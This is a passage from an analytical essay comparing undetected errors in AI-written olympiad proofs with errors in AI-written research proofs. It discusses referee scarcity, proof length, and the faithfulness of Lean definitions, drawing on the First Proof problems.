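If Zhou is right, the critic is wrong that the conjecture remains open, but could still be right about a fault in OpenAI's Lean code. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, and no specialist appears to have published a comparison of the definitions, so it is too early to say whether the code is faithful.

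### Why olympiad errors might carry over to research

The best reason to expect similar errors is that models leave out the same things in olympiad and research proofs. Petrov's judges found a model calling essential steps trivial, and the June referees found "standard arguments" in place of the hardest steps. Unjustified assumptions are also the largest class of mathematical error in LeanPRM. Learning to distrust the word "clearly" in olympiad scripts is therefore useful preparation for refereeing a model's research paper. People make this kind of error too, as the treatment-effects paper shows.

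Models also write persuasive but wrong proofs at both the olympiad and research levels. In February, models wrote confident proofs of all ten First Proof problems but correctly proved only two. The o3-based grader gave too much credit to polished but wrong olympiad solutions. Specialists seem harder to fool, at least when they have been told to look for errors. In June, all three referees rejected the solution to Problem 5 that was presented as complete. In at least five of the 22 solutions that did not pass, the system stated that its proof was incomplete.

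Both arguments are based on errors that somebody noticed. They make it plausible that the undetected errors are similar in kind, but they provide no evidence of how common those errors are.

### Why research may be different

*Length* makes undetected errors more likely. As an illustration, if each page of an accepted proof independently had a 5 percent chance of containing an undetected error, a 12-page First Proof solution would have a 46 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²), compared with 5 percent for a one-page olympiad solution. Readers probably take more care over a long paper, and many pages are routine, so the real increase may be smaller. Still, the share of known errors that GPT-5.4 mini missed was about four times as large in research papers as in contest proofs.

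*Missing definitions* make the formal statement harder to trust. Most contest problems use ideas that Mathlib already contains, yet Magenta's formaliser still produced some unfaithful statements. In research, whoever writes a Lean proof may have to define the central objects first, and a small mistake in a definition can change the theorem without causing an error message. The Connes dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to settle a claim that this has happened. The formalisation of class field theory suggests that missing definitions are becoming less of a barrier. Before long, models may be able to write the definitions, but there may be too few people to check them.

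Olympiad graders also have a reference solution, and to a large extent First Proof's referees did too. The organisers chose problems that people had already solved, and in their reports the referees often compare the systems' arguments with the human ones. First Proof is therefore closer to an olympiad than to ordinary research, and its referees probably had an easier task than the first readers of OpenAI's October papers. If referees miss errors even with a known solution, they will presumably miss more without one. Problem 3 is a limited example of this, since nobody knew the full answer.

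Qualified readers are scarce, and the shortage affects some papers more than others. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Howlett that grading a model's solution is a painful and thankless task. Howlett adds that refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, whereas the June referees had two days. But nine mathematicians worked through the unit-distance proof, and a result as famous as Navier–Stokes will attract more readers than any olympiad script, so errors in such papers are likely to be found. An error in one of the less prominent October papers could go unnoticed for years, particularly if the paper has no Lean proof and nobody needs its result.
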